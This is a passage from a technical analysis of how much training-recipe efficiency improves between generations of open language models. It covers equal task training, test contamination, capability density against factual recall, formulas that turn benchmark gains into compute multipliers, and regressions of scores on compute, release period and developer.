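On five harder benchmarks, the same extra training removed less of the gap.

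| Benchmark | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after equal task training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the last two gaps remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material was a poor match for MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, though some of the remaining gap could be real progress.

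### What the adjustment leaves open

The evidence doesn't show that recipes stopped improving in 2023, partly because some of it is imprecise. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead didn't come from practice. On GSM8K the estimate was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the true difference could be about six points in either direction. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9.

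Over-training is a bigger complication. The study found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, and the two used similar amounts of compute. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, Llama 2 70B had almost exactly the ideal balance of model size and training data, but Llama 3 8B used about 5.5 times as much compute as an ideally balanced model would need to reach the same loss. Their similar performance therefore suggests that the newer training recipe was about six times as efficient, or only two to three times with the original constants. Developers of newer models may have used most of their efficiency gains to make models smaller.

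It is also debatable whether practice should count as capability. A model that has worked through 600,000 mathematics problems has probably learned some mathematics as well as the format, in which case equal training removes part of a real difference in capability. And if an outsider only wants to predict the benchmark score that a developer will publish, practice contributes to that score. But practice has diminishing returns. A developer can go from almost no practice to plenty only once, so drift measured across that change will overstate the drift to expect in the next generation.

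Later work supports the basic finding but shows that the correction is sensitive to the choice of practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small Qwen mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset, so analysts who chose different datasets could get quite different estimates of drift.

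Wang and Heckel's alternative needs almost no training data. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, using reinforcement learning. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the initial question moved accuracy by less than 1%. Scores were nearly the same on questions held back from this practice, which suggests little overfitting.

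They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Almost all of the fine-tuned versions' reported average lead of 27% over the base model vanished, though DeepSeek's distilled version kept an advantage. Because these were all variants of one base model, the experiment tests post-training and provides little evidence about drift between generations. It also suggests that distillation adds something that practice alone doesn't, which is another reason to keep distilled models out of the fit.

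Equalising practice takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to fine-tune their models and 400 to evaluate them. For knowledge tests, switching to cloze questions removes much of the same distortion with almost no extra compute.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination occurs when test questions appear in the training data. Newer model generations are more exposed to it because a benchmark has had longer to spread across the web by the time they are trained. Outsiders can rarely check for it because, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, most developers publish no figures on the overlap and nobody else has the training data.

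Researchers can measure the effect by contaminating models deliberately. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* did this by pre-training models of up to 344 million parameters on web text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, and the gains came from memorisation. More training on fresh data reduced the effect. Long solutions were far harder to memorise than short ones, so a mathematics test that requires full working should be less affected by contamination than one that requires only a multiple-choice letter. The models were tiny by current standards, and much larger ones may memorise more.

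Contamination probably wasn't the main cause of the leads in the 2024 study. If newer models had memorised ARC and HellaSwag, they should have had an advantage in the cloze format too. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on score boundaries covers models up to March 2026, also found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. That finding covers only one test, so the safest choice is still a set of questions written after the newest model's training data was collected.

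### Skills improve at a given size, but factual recall barely does

Even without practice or leaks, the measured rate of progress depends on what the test covers. Two studies of open models give results that look incompatible.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to reach the same score. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 2.

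"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The paper relates size to loss by training small reference models, and loss to benchmark scores by using existing open models. Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Later work often quotes 3.5 months, or a factor of about 11 per year. In one example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release.

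*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether the same holds for obscure facts, using 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for the founding years of institutions or about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li related the scores of 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to their size and release date. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should have risen by 1.29 points per month. They rose by 0.13 points per month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

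Expressed in parameters, that is a gain of about 1.3× per year, with a range of roughly 0.9× to 1.8×. A plausible reason is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store a fact such as a founding year. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found in controlled experiments that language models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

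Li also compared standard benchmarks, using scores developers had published. At a fixed model size, scores rose by 2.0 points per month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they rose by only 0.03 points per month, though that figure is based on just ten models.

The factual-recall study should be treated with some caution. Li acknowledged producing the first version with AI agents in about four days. Sturb and LawrenceC re-ran the study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and judged about 9% of its questions to be ambiguous or wrong. They also found that its estimates of the size of closed models were unreliable. Correcting two problems cut the estimate for the largest from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the study's finding of no progress over time held in every check they made,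 including comparisons within each developer's own models. Li has since revised the scoring and removed many of the faulty questions.

Refusals may still hide some progress. Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and some newer models decline to answer much more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on one of the harder levels it refused 85% of the questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. If open developers' newer models also refuse more often, they could answer more questions correctly than their scores suggest.

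The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. Sturb and LawrenceC note that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts. Some of the growth in density may also come from training on material similar to the tests, since Xiao and colleagues' models span late 2023 and their benchmarks include MMLU and MATH.

### From parameters to FLOP

Both studies measure efficiency per parameter, but drift concerns efficiency per FLOP. Since training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the compute multiplier between two dense models with the same capability is the factor by which parameters fell divided by the factor by which tokens rose.

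Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with 8.75 times fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, 7.5 times as many. The compute multiplier is therefore 8.75 / 7.5, or about 1.2×. Almost all of the gain per parameter came from more training data.

Density can even rise while compute efficiency falls. An example is the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, whose drift appeared to be about 0.3× when its training data grew from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, its effective size rose from 11 billion to 23 billion parameters. Its density therefore doubled, which would count as more than three months of progress under the Densing Law.

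Training on more tokens per parameter lowers compute efficiency as measured by factual recall. If recall at a given model size stays flat while tokens per parameter roughly triple each year, as Epoch AI reports they do for open-weight models, a dense model needs about three times as much compute each year to recall the same number of facts. A developer could show strongly positive drift in mathematics and apparently negative drift in knowledge just because it trains small models for longer.

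Mixture-of-experts models have the opposite effect. Li found that recall follows a model's total parameters more closely than its active ones, while training compute depends on the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones. Li estimates that recall rises 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, so DeepSeek-V3 should score about 20 points higher on recall than a dense model with the same training compute. A developer's drift in knowledge may therefore jump once, when it switches from dense to mixture-of-experts models, and then settle.

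### Report knowledge, mathematics and a broad index separately

An outsider should therefore calculate a separate compute multiplier for each of these measures, with the slope fitted to that measure:

- **Knowledge:** cloze questions or short factual questions, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
- **Mathematics:** recent problems that require a full solution.
- **A broad index:** a stitched scale, built from benchmarks that the outsider has run in the same way on every generation.

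Base models are the better choice when developers release them, because their scores aren't affected by refusal training or by post-training on tasks like those in the test. Pre-training can still include such tasks, so if the budget doesn't allow training every model equally on the task before testing, the efficiency multiplier from any multiple-choice test is probably too high.

Base models are less informative about mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but well below them on difficult mathematics. They also found that the best scores on difficult mathematics for a given amount of compute have kept rising. Forecasting a finished model's mathematics score therefore requires a second multiplier, calculated from finished models with post-training compute included.

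## Turning a shift in a family's curve into a compute multiplier

The compute multiplier between two generations depends on the gain in score at equal compute and the slope of the curve, and a modest error in the slope can change the multiplier severalfold.

### The formula

Plot each model's score, in logits, against the base-10 logarithm of its training compute C, and suppose that both generations follow straight lines with the same slope b:

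old generation: logit = a_old + b log₁₀ C

new generation: logit = a_new + b log₁₀ C

If M is the compute multiplier, the old recipe needs M × C to reach the score that the new recipe reaches with C:

a_old + b log₁₀(M × C) = a_new + b log₁₀ C

The terms in C cancel and leave b log₁₀ M = a_new − a_old. The right-hand side is the gain in logits at equal compute, so

M = 10^(gain in logits / b)

Mertens and colleagues use the same formula to turn the effects of release period and developer into compute factors.

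Suppose an old model scores 40% on MMLU-Pro and a new one with the same compute scores 55%, after adjusting for guessing. (The raw scores would be 46% and 59.5%, since the test has ten options per question.) The logits of the adjusted scores are −0.405 and 0.201, a gain of 0.606. Mertens and colleagues fitted the slope to four groups of models, and each slope gives a different multiplier.

| Models used to fit the slope | Slope per tenfold compute (standard error) | Multiplier for a gain of 0.606 logits |
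|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 (0.192) | 5.9× |
| Major developers | 0.885 (0.142) | 4.8× |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 1.096 (0.240) | 3.6× |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 0.467 (0.116) | 20× |

The gain is the same in every row, so the difference between 3.6× and 20× comes entirely from the slope. Each slope is also uncertain. For the full sample, varying only the slope across its 95% range gives multipliers from about 3× to 29×.

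The lowest slope is probably too low. Errors in the compute estimates flatten a fitted line because they spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores. The larger half includes every OpenAI and Anthropic model in the sample, many with only estimated compute, and DeepSeek-V3, whose count is overstated. A slope that is too low makes the multiplier too high, so 20× is better treated as an upper limit.

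### Matched pairs

The simplest way to measure the gain is to find two models from successive generations with nearly equal compute and compare their scores on the same test. The outsider doesn't need enough models to fit a line to the new generation, and the slope enters only at the last step. The compute is seldom exactly equal, so the formula needs a correction:

M = (C_old / C_new) × 10^(gain in logits / b)

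StarCoder, a family of open models for writing code, is a convenient example because Ruan and colleagues list compute and scores for two of its generations. The largest first-generation model used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP and solved 34.1% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two second-generation models used roughly similar compute. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 used 5.9 × 10²² FLOP and solved 31.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter version used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and solved 35.4%.

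The line through the smallest and largest first-generation models rises by 0.93 logits per tenfold increase in compute. With that slope, the smaller StarCoder2 model gives a multiplier of 1.2× and the larger one gives 0.7×. Both come from the same new generation, so the recipe's compute efficiency at coding probably changed little.

A test of only 164 problems can't support a finer conclusion anyway, because chance alone makes the multiplier from one pair of models uncertain by about threefold in either direction, or somewhat less if the two models tend to fail on the same problems. The choice of test matters too. On MMLU, the smaller StarCoder2 model scored 38.7% with less compute than the first-generation model, which scored 32.1%. The improvement is clear, but the first generation scored so close to chance on MMLU that its slope there can't be used to turn the gain into a reliable multiplier.

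Pairs of models with similar scores are especially useful. If the scores are equal, the gain is zero, so the slope drops out of the formula and the multiplier is the ratio of the two models' compute. Interpolating between the two newer models suggests that the new recipe would need about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to match StarCoder's score of 34.1%, which gives a multiplier of 0.8× without using the old slope.

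The multiplier depends much more on the assumed slope when the two models used very different amounts of compute. Suppose a new model used ten times as much compute as the old one and gained 1.5 logits. An outsider has to decide how much of that gain the extra compute explains. At a slope of 1.096 the multiplier is 2.3×, at 0.789 it is 8×, and at 0.467 it is about 160×. This range is so wide that such a pair is nearly useless for estimating drift.

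### Fitting a curve to each generation

When both generations have several models, an outsider can fit a line to each generation and measure the horizontal gap between the two lines. Because this uses all the available models, one unusually good or bad model distorts the estimate less than it would in a matched pair.

If the lines aren't parallel and have separate slopes b_old and b_new, the same derivation gives

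log₁₀ M = [(a_new − a_old) + (b_new − b_old) log₁₀ C] / b_old

Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies M by 10^(b_new / b_old − 1). Suppose the multiplier is 3× at 10²³ FLOP and the old slope is 0.8. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the multiplier grows to 5.3× if the new slope is 0.9 and shrinks to 1.7× if it is 0.7.

Three models per generation are too few to tell which of these is happening. Suppose their compute spans a factor of ten in even steps, and their scores typically miss the line by 0.1 logits, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The standard error of each slope is then 0.14, and that of the difference between two such slopes is 0.2, which is twice the change in the example.

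It is therefore safest to measure the gap within the range of scores that both generations cover. Above the old generation's best score, the comparison depends on extrapolating the old curve.

### Borrowing from other families

Many generations have only one or two usable models. Two methods from 2024 use data from other developers to make up for this, and each helps with a different part of the problem.

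The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues improve the measurement of capability. They use three of their summary measures of benchmark scores, S, which together capture about 97% of the variation between models, and assume

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

logit of the score on a new task = β·S + α

Here f is the generation, θ_f contains its slopes, and ν_f contains its intercepts. β and α are the same for every model, so data from all developers help determine how general capability translates into performance on a particular task. But each generation has its own slopes and intercepts, so one model isn't enough to determine a generation's curve.

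Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capability into the compute that Llama 2 would have needed to match it. Dividing this equivalent compute by the model's actual compute gives its compute multiplier relative to Llama 2.

The researchers tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The capability measures generally predicted held-out scores with a lower mean squared error than training compute did. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, the capability measures did better in seven of eight comparisons.

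In these tests, the method used the larger models' existing scores on standard benchmarks to predict their results on other tasks. This is good evidence that benchmark scores predict one another, but it doesn't show that an outsider can predict a model's scores from its compute.

Later work is divided on how well the method performs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that it is more accurate than scaling laws based on compute or parameter count. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a newer method, BenchPress, had lower errors than the older method on public benchmark data with many missing scores. The older method needs a nearly complete set of scores for its core benchmarks, and fewer than 5% of the scores in the original data were missing. An outsider can avoid missing scores by running every benchmark on every model.

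Sloth, the other 2024 method, does help with the curve itself, because its slopes are shared. Maia Polo and colleagues also reduce benchmarks to a few underlying skills. For generation i and skill k, a model with s parameters and t training tokens has

skill = α_ik + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 (log s × log t)

A weighted sum of the skills then gives the logit of each benchmark score, adjusted for guessing. Only the intercept α_ik is specific to the generation, so a single model from that generation is enough to estimate it. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 30 generations, Sloth has 159 parameters to estimate, whereas a statistical model with a separate intercept for each generation and benchmark has 396.

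In the main held-out test, which used only the smallest model of each generation, Sloth's average error in percentage points was similar to or lower than that of a version without the shared skills, and Sloth often beat simpler methods based on total compute. The results were similar when the test used the two smallest models, which allowed the competing methods to fit a separate slope for each generation. Fitting separate slopes therefore seems to help little when there are so few models.

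Treating model size and data separately lets Sloth partly correct for over-training, but it also means that a higher intercept doesn't correspond to a single compute multiplier. Suppose a skill rises by 0.5 for each unit of log size and 0.1 for each unit of log tokens (using natural logarithms and no interaction), and the new generation's intercept is 0.4 higher. To match it, the old recipe would need 2.2 times the compute if only the model grew, 3.8 times if size and data grew in equal proportion, and 55 times if only the data grew. This matters in practice because Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depends mainly on model size and only slightly on data. Anyone who reports a multiplier from Sloth should say how they assume the old recipe would split extra compute between model size and data.

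A later paper, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), adds prediction intervals for models that nobody has evaluated. (The team overlaps with Sloth's and criticises Ruan and colleagues' method for fitting too many coefficients.) The paper treats each generation's efficiency as a random draw from a common distribution and assumes that the draws are independent. Under that assumption, Llama 2's efficiency would help predict Llama 3's only by improving the estimate of the overall distribution, whereas a study of drift has to estimate how closely the two are related.

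### The slopes of three Llama generations

Shared slopes are convenient, but the slopes of actual generations can differ. Ho and colleagues estimated them for three generations of Llama, with four models in each, by fitting

capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and capability comes from their stitched benchmark scale. They wanted to know how fast the whole field was improving. Taking each Llama slope k in turn, they calculated b for models from many developers and measured how quickly it rose each year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of exp(yearly rise in b / k).

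| Generation | Slope k | Yearly rise in b across the field | Field-wide rate per year (95% interval) | Llama's own slope on MMLU, in logits per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 1.65 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 or 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 0.79 |

The rates of 5×, 4× and 20× are three estimates of the same field-wide trend, and they differ only because each uses a different Llama slope. They don't measure Llama's drift, so they don't show that Meta improved four or five times faster with Llama 3.1 than before.

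A lower slope k raises these rates in two ways. Compute then explains less of the field's progress, so the yearly rise in b is larger, and the formula divides that larger rise by a smaller k. A matched pair avoids the first effect because the two models have the same compute.

These slopes also use natural logarithms, so k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The slopes per tenfold increase in compute are 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28. Using k in the base-10 formula without converting it would raise the central estimate, which is based on the average slope, from 6× per year to almost 60×.

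Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope and couldn't explain it. Distilling the smaller models would have flattened the line, but as far as they know, Meta didn't do that. Over-training doesn't explain the low slope either, since it tends to make the line steeper.

The last column of the table suggests one explanation. It uses the MMLU scores that Ruan and colleagues collected for the smallest and largest models of each generation, adjusted for guessing, with Llama 3 in place of Llama 3.1. The newest generation again has by far the lowest slope, but the slope already falls within the first generation. The original LLaMA gained 1.90 logits per tenfold increase in compute from 7 to 30 billion parameters, but only 0.97 from 30 to 65 billion, which is not far from Llama 3's 0.79.

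The logit doesn't fully straighten the curve, and Llama 3's models sit on its flatter upper part, so at least some of the flattening probably comes from their high scores rather than from a change in recipe. The same bend could help explain why Mertens and colleagues found a lower slope for larger models. When an old generation has several sizes, it is therefore better to take the slope from models that score about as well as the matched pair than from the whole range.

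### When a new recipe changes the slope

The best-documented case of a changed slope is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. In the revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues raise their estimates of the transformer's advantage from 6.3× to 7.9× at the lower performance level and from 26× to 29× at the higher one. Extending the two curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77×.

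These figures come from training small models of each type at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitting a line to each type's best results. Results are measured as loss minus the part that no model can avoid. On a logarithmic plot, the transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute.

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the lines for a modern transformer and a "retro" one had nearly the same slope. The retro version lacked four later improvements, including a newer activation function and a newer way of encoding word positions. This is encouraging for a study of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, which all build on the transformer. If later architectural changes mostly shift the line without changing its slope, a multiplier measured on medium-sized models should hold reasonably well for larger ones.

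One of two important exceptions is the mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues took its gain from the literature as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP from one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP from another. The estimates differ in size, but within each study the gain increases with compute. If that is right, the multiplier between a dense generation and a mixture-of-experts one is likely to be larger for bigger models.

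The other is data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that better data has been a major source of progress and that it shows up in benchmark scores more than in loss. That is plausible, and it limits how much we can learn about benchmark-based drift from a study of loss. Gains from data can also shrink with scale. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt once there was enough compute. A recipe whose advantage comes from careful filtering might therefore look better in a comparison of small models than it would at 10²⁵ FLOP.

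A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with the transformer, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers at scale and have done little of this for LSTMs. The largest figures also come from extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 352× advantage for early transformers at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than ten thousand times the compute of a typical run in their study.

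Among released models, the evidence for a changing slope is weak. Mertens and colleagues let the MMLU-Pro slope vary by release period and found 0.64 for the earliest models, 0.77 for the middle period and 0.80 for the latest. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the change from the earliest period to the latest runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are also compatible with a slope that nearly doubled.

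If slopes do change, the measured efficiency gain depends heavily on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that keeps the same mixture-of-experts recipe and trains larger models every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a dense transformer, over which they assume a constant 2× gain. Drift should therefore always be measured between a generation and the one immediately before it. Multiplying several of these generation-to-generation gains together can mislead, because each may apply at a different level of compute.

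### The procedure for the four families

The same steps apply to Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek:

1. Find models from successive generations whose compute differs by no more than about a factor of two, preferably with similar scores. Both should be base models if possible, and neither should be pruned or distilled.
2. Adjust the scores for guessing, convert them to logits and take the difference.
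3. Calculate the multiplier at a slope of 0.789, correct it for any difference in compute, and give the results at 0.467 and 1.096 as a range.
4. Where the older generation has several sizes, calculate the multiplier with its own slope as well.

The three standard slopes come from MMLU-Pro, so the last step is important for any other test. On MMLU, Llama 2 gained 1.49 logits per tenfold increase in compute, well above the top of the standard range. A gain of 0.3 logits on MMLU is a multiplier of 1.6× at Llama 2's slope and 2.4× at a slope of 0.789.

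The range covers only uncertainty about the slope. When two models have almost the same score, the three slopes give almost the same multiplier, so the range is narrow even if the test had too few questions to measure the gain precisely.

Recording the gain in logits next to the multiplier is also useful, because a forecast may not need the multiplier. If the outsider expects the next generation to repeat the 0.606-logit gain from the first example, the forecast at the same compute is the current score plus 0.606 logits, whether that gain corresponds to 3.6× or 20×. The slope matters again when the next model uses more compute. With ten times as much, the forecast rises by a further 0.47 to 1.10 logits, depending on which of the three slopes is used. For a model now at 55%, the predicted score would then be between 78% and 87%.

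## Telling drift between generations from differences between models

A new model that is above its developer's old curve may reflect a better recipe or may just be unusually good. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how much efficiency varies among models from the same developer and period. Mertens and colleagues provide the best available estimate of that variation.

### The regression

For a model i that developer j released in period t, they fit

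logit(score) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

C is training compute and β is the slope. The period term δ_t is the same for every model released in a period, so it measures progress shared by the whole field. The periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The developer term ν_j is the same for all of a developer's models and measures that developer's level. The residual ε_i is what remains for each model. The sample excludes reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering.

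With the earlier formula for the compute multiplier, Qwen's coefficient of 0.667 gives 10^(0.667/0.789), or 7.0×. The baseline is the group of small developers.

| Developer | Coefficient (standard error) | Compute multiplier over small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3× | 0.6–8× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8× | 1–23× |
| Qwen | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0× | 2.3–22× |
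| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5× | 37–99× |

The ranges overlap too much to rank DeepSeek, Meta and Qwen, and they understate the uncertainty because they hold the slope fixed. Changing the sample can also reverse the order. In the full sample, Qwen is about three times as efficient as DeepSeek, but among the larger models of major developers, DeepSeek is nearly six times as efficient as Qwen, even though the compute count for DeepSeek-V3 is overstated. Mistral has no separate estimate because it isn't among the ten main developers, but Mertens and colleagues report similar overall results when they add it.

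### How much each factor explains

Compute, period and developer are correlated. If newer models tend to be larger, for instance, either compute or period could explain their higher scores. Mertens and colleagues therefore use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in logit scores, the developer 14% and the period about 7%, leaving 47% unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%, developer and period together explain 19%, and 36% is unexplained.

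A factor that explains a small share of the variation can still matter to a forecaster, because the shares depend on how much each factor varies in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. The period term explains little of the variation by comparison, but its 0.69 logits would still lift a model from 50% to 67% at the same compute.

### The shared term depends on the sample

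The study uses that period term to get its headline estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period and the last. The same regression gives very different figures on other subsets.

| Sample | First to second period | Second to third period | Whole span | 95% range for whole span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 7.8× | 0.97× | 7.5× | 3.6–16× |
| Major developers (122) | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.2× | 0.7–7× |
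| Major developers, smaller half by compute (61) | 0.6× | 2.8× | 1.7× | 0.25–12× |
| Major developers, larger half by compute (61) | 40× | 1.3× | 51× | 4–700× |

Much of the gap between the estimates of 1.7× for small models and 51× for large ones comes from their different slopes. The gains are 0.26 and 0.80 logits, which convert to 2.0× and 8.0× at the slope for all major developers, 0.885. Even 8.0× is probably too high, because a slope that is too flat also inflates the gain in logits.

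There could still be a real difference. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations whose benefits grow with compute. If so, larger models would have gained more. But the best-documented of these innovations, the transformer, was already standard by 2022, so it can't explain a difference that appeared afterwards.

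In the full sample, estimated shared progress is almost eightfold between the first and second periods, then zero for most of a year. Two features of the data explain this pattern more plausibly than a real jump and halt in the field's progress.

The jump comes between September and October 2023, close to the November 2023 date at which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split their sample. Some of the eightfold gain may therefore be practice with the question format.

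The other is the date assigned to each model. Most of the sample comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The leaderboard records when someone uploaded a model, but many uploads are fine-tuned versions of much older base models. Zhang and colleagues counted the base models on the leaderboard and found that between January and March 2025 it still received 49 variants of Mistral 7B and 23 of Llama 2, both released in 2023. Dating these variants to 2025 makes the recipes of the latest period look less advanced than those developers were using.

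Mertens and colleagues tried quarterly periods and a smooth time trend, and their developer estimates barely changed. This makes the developer levels more credible, but the checks use the same models and dates, so they can't correct either problem. For a study of the major open developers, 2.2× is the more relevant figure for shared progress, though its range includes the possibility of no progress.

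### Where a developer's drift ends up

Because each developer's level is fixed, drift ends up mainly in the residuals. Suppose a developer gains 3× on the rest of the field with each new generation, and releases the same number of models in each of three generations. Its fixed level will match the middle generation, so the oldest models will have residuals averaging −0.38 logits and the newest +0.38. The output would look the same if the recipe had never changed and the developer had released poor models early and good ones later.

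The 41× gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile models could include substantial drift between generations. If the residuals roughly follow a normal distribution, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.50 logits, or a factor of 4.3 in compute. If every main developer had moved by 3× per generation relative to the field, some upwards and some downwards, drift would account for 38% of the residual variance. Removing it would reduce the gap to about 18×.

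Drift can also inflate the estimated slope. A developer often uses more compute for each generation while improving its recipe. If its compute grows tenfold per generation and its efficiency triples relative to the field, its scores rise as though the slope were 48% steeper. A regression that includes many such developers will overestimate the return to compute and underestimate the drift.

### What the scatter consists of

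Much of the remaining variation has little to do with how well a developer pre-trains its models.

The 770 leaderboard entries in the sample come from only 211 base models. When the token count for fine-tuning was missing, Mertens and colleagues used the base model's count, so fine-tuned variants of the same base often have the same compute estimate but very different scores.

Zhang and colleagues report an extreme case, a variant of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best variants of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The outlier's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", which suggests it was tuned to score well on benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

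On MMLU-Pro, where base models already score close to the best fine-tuned ones, fine-tuning probably adds more unusually low scores than unusually high ones. On mathematics, fine-tuning can add both.

A model specialised for code or mathematics may score poorly for its compute on a broad test, and specialisation may also explain the 186× gap on MATH Level 5. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly improved models' ability to follow instructions, but could improve or worsen their reasoning.

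Over-training alone would make an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, differ about threefold in apparent efficiency, according to the earlier Chinchilla calculation.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how much an error in estimated compute can matter. In the decomposition, going from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 adds 2.9 logits for compute and subtracts 1.3 for model-specific effects. That subtraction is equivalent to GPT-4.5 using its compute 44 times less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's usual level, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. If GPT-4.5's estimated compute were ten times too high, correcting it would remove 0.8 of the 1.3 logits.

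Only a few models depend on such estimates. When Mertens and colleagues excluded them and repeated the analysis on the remaining 793 models, the shared progress was still 0.7 logits. They took another 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, the group behind MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of that leaderboard's scores themselves.

### Differences in data and architecture

Some of the scatter comes from choices that developers document. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It excluded fine-tuned and mixture-of-experts models, which avoids several of the problems above.

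They first predicted each model's benchmark scores from its parameter and token counts, using a method based on decision trees. Adding details of the architecture and the training data then reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

| Benchmark | Average error from size and tokens (points) | Average error with all features (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 6.04 | 5.10 |
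| HumanEval (code) | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 9.51 | 6.85 |

Most of the error remains, so an outsider who reads every technical report still can't explain most of the differences between models. The documented features are also coarse, since two developers can both report 60% web text but filter it quite differently.

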